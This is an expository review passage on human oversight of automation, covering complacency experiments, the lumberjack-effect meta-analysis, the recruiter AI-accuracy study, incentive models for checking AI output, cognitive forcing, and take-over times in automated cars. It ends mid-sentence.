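The number of failures cannot explain the difference. Over the ten blocks before the shutdown, the more reliable constant aid missed 20 faults, the less reliable one missed 70, and the variable aid missed 45. The people whose aid missed 70 had the most chances to practice catching misses, but they did not do best, and the two subgroups with constant reliability did not differ significantly. This seems to conflict with the search experiments, in which rare targets were much easier to miss than common ones.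 But the subgroups were small, and failures were not rare even with the better aid, which missed a fault about once every five minutes.

The group with constant reliability made fewer detections but did not perform significantly better in the manual tasks. This fits the definition of complacency better than it fits a sensible shift of effort to more important work.

Complacency of this kind is hard to see while the aid is working. Suppose an aid catches 14 of 16 faults and its supervisor notices 30 percent of the rest. Together they catch 14.6 on average. A second aid catches only 9, but its supervisor notices 80 percent of the rest, so their average is also 14.6. A manager who looked only at the totals would think the two pairs equally safe. If both aids then stopped working and the supervisors kept their old habits, the first supervisor would catch about 5 of 16 faults and the second about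 13.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this type with 40 participants. When people also had manual tasks to do, those whose aid had constant reliability became substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes. When they only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very well whether or not the aid's reliability was constant. In these experiments, then, people became complacent only when the aid was predictable and something else required their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the later research, also links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one.

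Supervisors can lose track of a system when they have too much to do as well as when they have too little. Mackworth's participants had only the clock to watch, and they missed more signals as time went on. The participants in the flight simulation missed failures because they were busy with other tasks. Giving a bored supervisor a second job might therefore relieve the boredom but make complacency more likely.

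Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation when the real cause is a more complex process of deciding under uncertainty, which depends on the case, the operator's skills and the design of the aid. This objection applies less to the flight simulation, because its groups had the same displays and tasks and differed only in the aid's pattern of reliability. But the simulation doesn't show that a radiologist or a pilot who misses something has been complacent in the same way.

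### Eighteen experiments compared

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They wanted to know whether a system that does more of the work leaves people worse off when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

They first needed a way to compare how automated different systems were, so they distinguished four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might draw attention to an abnormal symptom, combine symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or control the pump that delivers the drug. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more at any stage or extends to a later stage.

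Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, then compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs of conditions on which the rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If performance gets worse with every increase in automation, the rankings disagree on all three pairs and tau is −1. If the rankings agree on one pair and disagree on two, tau is −1/3.

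| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance, somewhat lower workload, lower awareness and worse performance after a failure. The workload result was borderline, and in two experiments workload rose strongly with automation. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, workload did not differ significantly between levels of automation, so participants lost understanding without feeling that their job had become easier.

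The pattern was strongest in the six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected the action. Their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation in a way that helps them take over. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's conclusion about passive processing.

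The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after the automation failed, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of them, Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The finding makes sense psychologically, but other laboratories need to confirm it.

The method has other weaknesses. Onnasch and colleagues treated conditions as tied whenever the difference between them was not statistically significant, so they could have missed real effects in small experiments. They also counted some errors, such as following bad advice from the automation, as evidence of lost awareness, which is close to the circular reasoning Flach warned about. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

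Results also varied widely between studies. Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared many ways of dividing a dynamic control task between person and computer. When Onnasch and colleagues ranked its results, awareness tended to rise with automation (tau +0.60) and performance after a failure hardly changed (+0.03), so this experiment alone gave little reason to worry about automating more.

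Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation to get its benefits while keeping people involved. Onnasch and colleagues doubted that any level offers these benefits without a drawback, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. Where it matters that people can take over, they recommended leaving them at least some part in selecting and carrying out actions. A system that works faster than a person can decide would lose much of its speed under this recommendation.

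### Professional operators in a simulated nuclear plant

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. In an earlier exchange with Kaber, they had questioned how much the 18 experiments could show about such settings. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from many interactions and is essentially unpredictable. If so, results from students using joysticks may not apply to control room crews, however many such results researchers combine.

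The operators tested a nuclear plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three levels of automation from a computerised procedure system. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation did not handle this fault significantly worse, and they scored higher on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had "little to offer designers" of complex systems.

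Four defenders of the model, three of whom co-wrote the meta-analysis, replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pointed out that the stuck valve was part of the plant and that the automated aid kept working. The model is about what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong advice. A working aid that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve, and more help might improve it further. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because nobody in the study had to take over from a failed aid.

 

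The awareness measure is also limited because it tested only whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Someone with good general knowledge of the plant could therefore score well after losing track of current events. Endsley's freeze method avoids this problem because operators have to report the current values.

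Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. This is true but matters less, because the claim that automation harms performance after a failure can be tested separately. Wickens and colleagues gave more weight to the operators' own ratings, which did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. But such ratings show how people felt about the job, and the crews' performance did not support them.

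Their last objection was that the study may have been too small, with eight crews in each counterbalanced condition. If eight crews each worked with both a low and a high degree of automation, the average difference between the two would have to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences for a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Smaller effects would be more likely to be missed, and they could matter a great deal in a nuclear plant.

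Wickens and colleagues accepted that the meta-analysis lacked professional operators in realistic settings, and they reasonably called the model's application to such work an open question. The plant study gives no good reason to think professionals are immune to the out-of-the-loop problem, but the experiments with students cannot show how badly it affects professionals.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to test professional crews in a realistic simulator, with some aids that select the action and some that don't. The aid would have to fail without warning, by stopping in some runs and by giving wrong advice in others. Before the failure, the researchers would measure routine performance and pause the simulation to ask the crews about the current state of the plant. If crews whose aid had selected the actions recovered more slowly and had understood less before the failure,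 the result would support the lumberjack model and its explanation, lost awareness. If they recovered more slowly but had understood just as much, faded skill would be a better explanation. If they recovered equally well, Jamieson and Skraaning would be right, provided the study was large enough to rule out a difference that matters in practice.

The main obstacle is getting a large enough sample. Each crew provides only one good observation of an unexpected failure, because afterwards they will be watching for another. Professional crews and full-scope simulators are also scarce.

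## Effort when the machine is usually right: the recruiter experiment

A supervisor who is alert and understands the system may still not check it, because checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less hard when the machine is more accurate. He predicted that a better AI could lead to worse decisions, because the people using it would stop thinking for themselves.

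### The recruiters and their tools

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform. Each had at least a year of recruiting experience, and they charged about $40 an hour on average. The job advertisement described a consultancy screening applicants for a large client, so the work looked like an ordinary contract.

Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. They rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from data on people who had taken an OECD test of adult skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at mathematics. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

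He randomly divided the recruiters into four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. The others read in their instructions that their AI's recommendations were right in about 75 percent of cases, about 85 percent, or more than 99 percent. The first two tools were real prediction algorithms, while the third reported the correct answer. Everyone assessed four applications alone and eight more with their group's AI, if it had one, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results cover the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

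In this table, the figures for the groups with AI are the unaided group's average plus the difference that Dell'Acqua estimated.

| Stated accuracy of the AI | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

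Recruiters with the 75 percent tool did slightly better than those with the 85 percent tool, as Dell'Acqua had predicted, but the evidence is weak. In yes-or-no decisions the gap was one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time if the tools had the same effect (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on the 10-point score, which combines the decision with the recruiter's confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Dell'Acqua had preregistered both measures.

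The effect on time was much stronger. Recruiters with the worse tool spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. But recruiters with the better tool put in almost as much effort as those working alone, so the difference came more from the worse tool raising effort than from the better one lowering it. The number of sections recruiters clicked open did not differ significantly, so the extra time did not go into uncovering more information.

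### Doubts about the result

Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the employer would have done best to remove the recruiters. The tool that was right 85 percent of the time would have been about 11 percentage points more accurate alone than the recruiters who used it. They departed from its advice in about 26 of every 100 cases. To get 74 decisions right, they must have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations, which means that rejecting good advice led to more wrong decisions than accepting bad advice.

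By the same arithmetic, recruiters using the worse tool would have corrected about 24 of its 25 errors and overturned 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. People who were right 72 percent of the time unaided are unlikely to have found almost every error, so one of the reported figures may be wrong.

Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the worse tool to experienced recruiters. With that tool, recruiters who reported considerable experience made 3.1 percentage points more correct decisions than similar recruiters without AI, while the less experienced gained 0.4 points. With the nearly perfect tool, the experienced gained 10.9 points and the less experienced 16.8. He suggests that experienced people rely more on their own judgement, which helps when the advice is poor and hurts when it is nearly perfect. This is plausible, but the standard errors are too large to rule out chance for either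 difference between the two groups.

He also writes that recruiters with the worse tool learned to work with it and improved. They did improve, but no more than recruiters without AI. Their advantage over that group was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second.

Another problem is the wording of the instructions. Collins notes that they described the better tool as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some" mistakes. Recruiters may have responded to these phrases rather than to the percentages. If so, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it less enthusiastically.

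The paper was unpublished when Collins wrote in December 2024, and in May 2026 the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cited it as a 2022 working paper. Collins called for a replication that varied the wording, and expected the effect on time to hold up better than the effect on accuracy. Neither he nor the institute mentions a completed replication. For now, the experiment is fairly good evidence that people work harder when they expect poor advice, but not that employers should give them poor advice.

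### When skipping the check is reasonable

Not checking can be a sensible choice for the person who makes it. A reviewer gains from checking a machine's output only if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the machine is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error if she checks, L her own loss if the error gets through, and c the effort of checking, in the same units as L. Suppose the machine errs in 2 percent of cases, she catches half of the errors she looks for, L is 20 and c is 1. Checking gains her 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2 on average, which is less than c, so she is better off not checking. If society's loss from the same error is 500, checking gains society 5 on average, which is five times c.

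With these values, checking is worth it for the reviewer only if the machine errs more than 10 percent of the time, but it is worth it for society once the error rate exceeds 0.4 percent. Between those rates, a self-interested reviewer will skip checks that everyone else would want her to make.

A more accurate machine lowers p, and with it the incentive to check, which can make the final result worse. If the machine errs in 12 percent of cases, the reviewer checks and catches half of the errors, so 6 percent get through. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 8 percent, she stops checking, because checking isn't worth the effort below 10 percent, and all 8 percent get through. An upgrade that leads her to stop checking improves the result only if it brings the error rate below 6 percent.

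Dell'Acqua's mathematical model has the same consequence, but it assumes that a person who makes the effort always gets the right answer, which was far from true of his recruiters. An employer gains less from making people use their own judgement when that judgement is worse.

An employer can try to raise L, the reviewer's loss from a missed error, which depends on the penalty and the chance that anyone traces the error to her. A penalty of 200 with a one-in-ten chance of discovery gives an L of 20. L would have to exceed 100 before she checked, which would take a penalty of more than 1,000 or audits that trace more than half of the missed errors. Making checks quicker also helps, but c would have to fall below 0.2. Training alone would not be enough, because even a reviewer who caught every error would gain only 0.4 from a check, less than the current c of 1.

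The formula leaves out the harm from overturning correct outputs, which was the recruiters' bigger problem. If an employer punishes only missed errors, a reviewer has good reason to reject anything doubtful.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, make a similar argument about people who can either accept an AI's answer or work one out themselves. In their model, a correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and working it out takes effort. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if

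P(AI correct) ≥ P(person correct) − effort / (reward + penalty)

If the reward and penalty are both 1 and the effort counts as a loss of 0.2, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 85 percent of the time will accept advice from an AI that is right only 75 percent of the time. She knows the AI is worse, but answering herself would improve her accuracy too little to justify the effort. Higher stakes shrink this margin, and a bonus for correct independent answers can remove it.

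Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people who classified 30 distorted photographs. People were better than the AI on ten of the images, the AI was better on another ten, and the two were about equal on the rest. One group earned 0.06 for every correct answer. A second earned 0.03, plus 0.03 if they had worked out the answer themselves. A third earned 0.03, plus 0.06 if they had worked out the answer themselves and the AI had low confidence in its own.

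The selective bonus reduced reliance on bad advice and improved the results. The fixed bonus led some people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy, presumably because it also paid them to work alone where the AI was better. Selective bonuses look more promising, but they depend on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, and they give reviewers no extra reason to look for errors it makes confidently.

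### Incentive, inability and inattention

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat motivation as a separate condition of effective oversight. They say the person needs the power to change what the system does or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and "fitting intentions", meaning she wants to reduce the risk. A reviewer who has a working stop button and knows exactly when to press it is still ineffective if she lacks the motivation to use it.

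They also distinguish a lack of will from a failure of attention. Their example is a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that her mind inevitably wanders. She may want very much to prevent accidents, but she lacks the self-control the job requires, which nobody could reasonably expect her to have.

The right remedy depends on which condition is missing. Better incentives can help a reviewer who could find the errors but has no reason to look. If she can't recognise an error when she sees one, d is zero and no value of L makes checking worthwhile, so she needs training, better information or a different task rather than incentives. If her attention drifts, a break or a shorter watch is more promising than a reward, which produced only a brief recovery in the monitoring experiments.

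An employer could find out whether reviewers lack ability, incentive or attention by giving them some cases with known errors. If they miss the errors even when told to examine those cases closely, they lack the ability. If they find the errors when told to look closely but miss them in ordinary work, the cause is either incentive or attention, and a lasting improvement after a reward was introduced would point to incentive.

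### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives for its recommendations, and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. Designers had hoped that explanations would help people catch more errors. The researchers tested cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine in which a quick judgement is interrupted so that the person has to think. For example, a doctor might have to rule out an alternative diagnosis before settling on the obvious one.

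Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with explanations, and was right 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so participants could catch the error by looking at the photograph.

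Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them were also warned when the AI was uncertain. Others were given a form of cognitive forcing, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient to remove only 8 percent of the time. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27 percent. It also reduced how often people removed the ingredient that the AI had wrongly chosen, from 64 to 48 percent. People with no AI still did much better, picking the right ingredient 49 percent of the time.

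Cognitive forcing did not improve performance across all the meals. People picked the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with it and 56 percent without it. They did better with it when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that they did worse when the AI was right, falling from roughly 72 to 67 percent. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

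Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a 5-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them a little less on average, but these differences were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and preferred least, and this correlation is better evidence of dislike than the average ratings. An employer who chose the system its users liked most could easily pick one that led them to accept more errors.

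### Who benefits from cognitive forcing

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys demanding thought, and split participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, from 2 to 11 percent among people high in need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 percent, not a significant change.

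The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier measure, picking the right ingredient to remove: one group rose from 8 to 29 percent and the other from 9 to 26 percent. The difference between the groups may therefore have as much to do with the difficulty of the second step as with motivation. People high in need for cognition gained the most from forcing, but they were also the ones who significantly disliked it.

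*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a larger experiment at Beijing Normal University on how 1,000 students used ChatGPT. There too, a general willingness to think hard mattered more than wanting to know whether the chatbot's claims were accurate. The article also quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who expects doctors and judges to put up with more friction than consumers would. The meal experiment can't test this, because its participants did a trivial task for $2.50 and a small chance of a bonus. Professionals have more to lose from an error, but they may also have hundreds of cases waiting, and a 30-second delay on each of 200 cases adds an hour and forty minutes.

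*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies AI-assisted writing, warns that friction can increase mental load, worsen performance and reduce trust when it is too disruptive.

### Support that people want to use

Buçinca (2024) suggests in *Optimizing Decision-Maker's Intrinsic Motivation for Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* that people disliked forcing because it relied on outside pressure. She proposes building instead on intrinsic motivation, the interest and enjoyment people find in the work itself. Psychologists link this motivation to a sense of competence and to autonomy, or some control over what one does. An AI that always supplies the answer may weaken both.

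*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that varied its help from one decision to the next. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. The system could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help. The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help at random. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that finds the actions with the best results, to work out which kind suited which situation and person. They designed some versions of the system to help people decide correctly and others to teach them to do the task alone.

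In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people made significantly more correct decisions with the versions that aimed at accuracy than with an AI that always gave a recommendation. Harvard's engineering school reports that in many cases the person and AI together outperformed either alone. It also says the study has since been published in a journal. According to Buçinca, people also enjoyed the task more with the personalised support.

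The gain in accuracy would probably be smaller in real use. The system used information about whether the AI's recommendation was correct, so it could learn to withhold wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A real system would have to rely on an estimate of the AI's uncertainty, and would make mistakes when the AI was confident but wrong.

Teaching people proved harder than improving accuracy. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition, meaning those who least enjoy hard thinking, learned significantly more from the versions that aimed at learning than from those that aimed at accuracy. The advantage was not significant for other participants or in any later experiment. People low in need for cognition also rarely asked for help when it came only on request. Leaving people free to ask supports their autonomy, but this group may then go without the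 help.

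## Take-over requests in automated cars

When an automated car stops driving itself, its driver has to resume a task she has not been doing, much as people did when their expert system failed in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. Unlike them, she is in a moving car, and she usually has to take over within seconds.

What a driver does before taking over depends on the type of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels from 0 to 5. With partial automation (level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. With conditional automation (level 3), the driver may look away and do something else until the car issues a take-over request, a signal to resume driving.

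Partial automation leaves the driver with a vigilance task, and people have died when drivers failed at it. Conditional automation removes that task because the car is supposed to detect when it reaches its limits. But the driver may then know nothing about the surrounding traffic when she has to take over.

A car can announce some take-over requests well in advance. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, gives the example of a known motorway exit. If the lane markings disappear or a traffic jam disperses, the car itself may have only a few seconds' notice. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when it is too late to act, for example because the car has reached an obstacle.

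### From the signal to the first action

The driver first has to notice the signal. She then looks up at the road, moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals, works out what the traffic is doing, chooses a response and carries it out. Some of these steps overlap, since she can reach for the wheel while she is still looking around.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite a 2013 simulator experiment that timed several of the steps in taking over. On average, drivers looked away from their other task after 0.5 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but took about 3 seconds to check a mirror.

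*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines take-over time as the interval between the request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's intervention. Many experimenters count turning the steering wheel two degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10 percent as an intervention. This makes take-over times easy to compare between experiments, but they don't show whether the driver did the right thing. A driver who slams on the brakes without checking the mirror can have the same take-over time as one who has seen that the lane behind her is clear.

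### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 mean or median take-over times. The average was 2.1 seconds with partial automation and 2.8 seconds with conditional or higher automation. This gap is unsurprising, since drivers with partial automation are supposed to be watching the road already. Researchers also tended to give drivers with more automation longer time budgets and something else to do.

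To isolate the effect of each condition, Zhang and colleagues looked at experiments that had varied one thing and kept the rest the same. These are some of the average differences:

| Condition | Compared with | Difference in take-over time |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget | Short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
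| Other traffic | No traffic | +0.49 s |
| Visual task, hands free | No other task | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate | Unexpected request | −0.54 s |
| Any request | No request | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over | First take-over | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration | Visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration are less certain, because each comes from five studies or fewer.

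Holding a phone or tablet slows drivers' take-overs much more than looking at a fixed screen does. This may be partly because drivers have to put the device down and move their arms back. In a separate experiment by members of the same group, these movements took longer than noticing and processing the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend against using handheld devices if a take-over could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

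The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers' statistical model of all 520 take-over times estimates that a handheld device added only 0.56 seconds to a typical urgent take-over. This figure may be lower partly because people hurry more when the situation is urgent, whatever they are holding.

Practice also makes the averages harder to apply to real roads. Drivers responded about a second faster to the second take-over request in an experiment than to the first, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people experienced several conditions. A participant who has had three requests in the past half-hour expects another, but a car owner who has had none for months is more like a participant in her first trial, and may be even slower.

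### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A time budget of five seconds may be unsafe even if drivers take over in 2.8 seconds on average, because most could respond in time and some could still crash. Suppose that drivers of one car take 2.5 seconds on average but one in a hundred takes longer than seven, while drivers of another take 3 seconds on average but only one in a thousand takes longer than seven. With a seven-second budget, 10,000 requests would produce 100 late responses in the first car and 10 in the second, so the second car would be much safer despite its slower average.

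Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average take-over times also tended to have more variable times (r = 0.82), so the averages do contain some information about slow responses. But the averages they collected ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual times must have varied more widely because each average covered a group of people.

The published averages also leave out participants who never responded. If nine drivers take over in three seconds and the tenth never responds and hits the obstacle, the reported average can still be three seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a generally safe time budget. They note that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, which ordinary experiments are unlikely to capture.

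### Why people take longer when they have longer

Drivers with larger time budgets take over later. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found these averages for the most common budgets:

| Time budget | Average take-over time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

The average of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. These drivers could presumably have acted much sooner but had no reason to. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they are motivated to respond. With time to spare, people check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over.

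The same distinction may explain why the researchers found no consistent effect of age, even though reactions slow as people get older and some experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to, or they may get less absorbed in other tasks.

A fast take-over is therefore not always a good one. In the 2013 experiment, drivers braked and steered more abruptly with a five-second budget than with a seven-second one. If an engineer saw that drivers needed only three of the seven seconds and cut the budget to four, drivers would probably respond sooner, but they would lose time they had been using to look around. The change would still seem justified if the engineer looked only at the average response time.

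### How long it takes to understand the traffic

Lu and colleagues measured understanding separately from action. They showed 34 people animated clips of driving on a three-lane motorway at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h), seen from the driver's seat with mirrors. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on an overhead view of the road and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or as fast as their own.

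Two groups watched clips that started at different times but ended in exactly the same traffic situation. Differences between the groups were therefore more likely to come from viewing time than from some situations being easier to remember. In 23 of the 24 situations, the group that watched longer made smaller errors about speed.

Participants identified which lanes the cars were in about as well after 3 seconds as after 20. Their judgements of the number of cars stopped improving significantly after about 7 seconds, and their judgements of the cars' distances after about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

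Speed takes longer to judge because a person must first find a car and then watch its position change. The participants' eye movements fit this explanation. At first they divided their time about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, but after about seven seconds they looked mostly ahead and switched to the mirrors less often. Speed also matters a great deal for projection, Endsley's third level of situation awareness. A car 40 metres behind in the next lane leaves room to change lanes if it is keeping pace, but perhaps not if it is closing fast.

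The figure of 20 seconds may be too high for the most dangerous cars. The other cars in the clips were at most 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's own, and drivers would probably notice a car closing at 40 km/h much sooner. But the participants were attentive young people at an engineering university who knew that a test was coming and had no other task to put down. Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time that real drivers need.

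The participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Those who felt they had too little time did not do significantly worse than the others. Whether drivers feel ready is therefore a doubtful basis for deciding when they can resume control.

### Finding hazards after a take-over

Placing cars on a map is an artificial task, but studies of hazard detection gave similar results. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues had people in a simulated automated car spend more than a minute on another task without looking at the road. They then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared, which is one that a driver has to anticipate, such as a place where a pedestrian might step out. A comparison group drove by hand throughout.

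Eye tracking showed that people who had driven by hand detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than those who had only four seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a latent pedestrian hazard as accurately as if they had been driving all along. This is close to the seven seconds participants needed to count the cars in the clips, although the two experiments measured awareness in very different ways.

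Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, mention a later experiment in which drivers were also more likely to detect hazards with six seconds than with four. They point out that drivers in urgent situations can grab the wheel or brake after about one second, but doubt that this is enough time to understand what is happening.

In their own experiment, 32 participants watched clips in which a car ahead had stopped, and had to decide whether to move left, move right or only brake. Other cars blocked some of the escape routes. Overall, participants remembered the surrounding traffic about as well as in clips without a hazard. But when they had only one second, they remembered it less well if there was a hazard, presumably because they stared at the stopped car instead of checking the rear-view mirror. A sudden danger may therefore distract a driver from the traffic she needs to know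 about to avoid that danger.

However, people who remembered more of the traffic were only somewhat better at choosing the right action, which fits the moderate association between awareness and performance in other fields. To move left safely, a driver needs to know only about the left lane rather than all six cars around her. The time needed to reconstruct the whole scene is therefore an upper estimate of how long many simple decisions take.

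### The distances on a motorway

At 28 metres per second, each of these times corresponds to a considerable distance:

| What has happened | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver looks away from her other task | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| Hands are on the wheel | 1.5 s | 42 m |
| Driver first steers or brakes | 2.8 s | 78 m |
| She knows how many cars are nearby | 7 s | 196 m |
| She knows how far away they are | 12 s | 336 m |
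| She is still improving at judging their speeds | 20 s | 560 m |

The times are from different experiments, so no driver would follow this schedule exactly. The last three are also measured from when she looks at the road, which adds about half a second and 14 metres. Even so, an average driver starts to steer or brake almost 120 metres before she knows how many cars are around her.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to resume control. At about 100 km/h, the car covers 280 metres in that time. If the driver takes over after 2.8 seconds, about 200 metres remain, and she can stop before an obstacle at the end of that distance by braking gently, at 1.9 metres per second squared. If she had seven seconds instead of ten, she would need to brake at about 3.3 metres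 per second squared, and with five seconds at about 6.4, which is hard braking.

Ten seconds is therefore more than enough time to stop in the lane. It is longer than the eight seconds drivers needed for latent hazards, but shorter than the 12 seconds participants needed to learn the positions of other cars. A driver who has to change lanes has a harder task than one who only has to slow down. Even braking requires attention to the surrounding traffic, since the car behind may hit a driver who brakes hard without looking in the mirror.

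Pampel and colleagues expected the first conditionally automated systems to work only in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic jams. At 30 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in ten seconds, compared with 280 metres at about 100 km/h. But if the jam ends because traffic is speeding up, the driver has to take over just as the car begins to cover more distance each second.

### If nobody responds

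Some drivers will not respond to a take-over request within any practical time budget, for instance because they are asleep or ill. UN Regulation 157, the international regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, therefore requires the car to slow down and stop by itself if the driver does not respond. The regulation's terms for the request and this fallback are "transition demand" and "minimum-risk manoeuvre".

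If the car can stop by itself when the driver does not respond, a missed request need not lead to a crash, so the slowest responses are less dangerous. They still carry some risk, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle to everyone behind it. This fallback helps less when the driver responds too early, because the car no longer stops by itself once the driver has taken over. For example, a driver might grab the wheel after one second and swerve into an occupied lane.

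### Adjusting the time budget to the driver

No fixed time budget suits every situation, because drivers need longer in heavy traffic than on an empty road. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long a driver will take and add a suitable margin. They call this margin the takeover buffer, and define it as the time that remains after she has resumed control:

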